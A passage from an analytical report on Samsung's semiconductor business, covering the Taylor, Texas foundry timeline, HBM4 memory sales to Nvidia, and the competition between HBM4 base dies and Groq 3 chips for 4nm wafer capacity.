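황 reported that Samsung's Taylor plant would begin initial operations at the end of 2026, with a target of mass production in 2030. The 2030 date is hard to reconcile with the plan for Tesla's chips. It may refer to full output, or it may be an error. 황 also reported that Samsung intended to start building a second factory at Taylor before the end of 2026, but a month later Samsung told investors only that it was considering further factories, without giving a location or date.

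In the short term, the Taylor plant will probably make the foundry's losses harder to eliminate, because Samsung has to pay for engineers and equipment there before customers buy many wafers. Some of the money Samsung earns from a full 4nm line in South Korea, including from the Groq 3, will in effect pay for starting 2nm production in Texas.

### Nvidia as a memory customer

Nvidia also buys memory from Samsung, including HBM4, which Samsung began mass-producing in February 2026. Samsung doesn't publish its sales to Nvidia, but its total memory sales in the third quarter were about 175 times the upper estimate for the Groq 3. Memory therefore almost certainly makes up most of what Nvidia buys from Samsung.

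Samsung's HBM4 sales also bring work to its foundry, which makes the memory's 4nm base dies. An NVL72 rack with only Samsung memory would contain 576 of these dies, eight for each GPU, so the foundry would benefit from the rack's sale even though TSMC makes the GPUs. Samsung cited growth in base dies and strong sales of advanced chips to global customers when explaining the foundry's better third quarter, but it did not name the Groq 3.

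This also means two of Nvidia's products need wafers from the same full line. If Nvidia asks for more HBM4 and more Groq 3 chips at once, Samsung may have to choose which to supply first. It would have good reason to choose HBM4, because it can't sell a memory stack without the base die beneath it. Its memory business also has an operating margin of roughly 75%, while its foundry apparently still loses money. Samsung has already sold all the high-bandwidth memory it expects to make in 2027, and customers are asking for more.

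The pressure on Samsung's 4nm capacity could ease later in 2027. Samsung plans to begin mass production of HBM4E in the first half of that year and increase it in the second. If TSMC makes the base dies for Nvidia's custom version, as Shaik reported, Samsung will need fewer 4nm wafers for Nvidia's memory and could use some of them for the Groq 3 instead. The foundry would then depend more on Nvidia's LPU orders while Nvidia was preparing to replace the chip.
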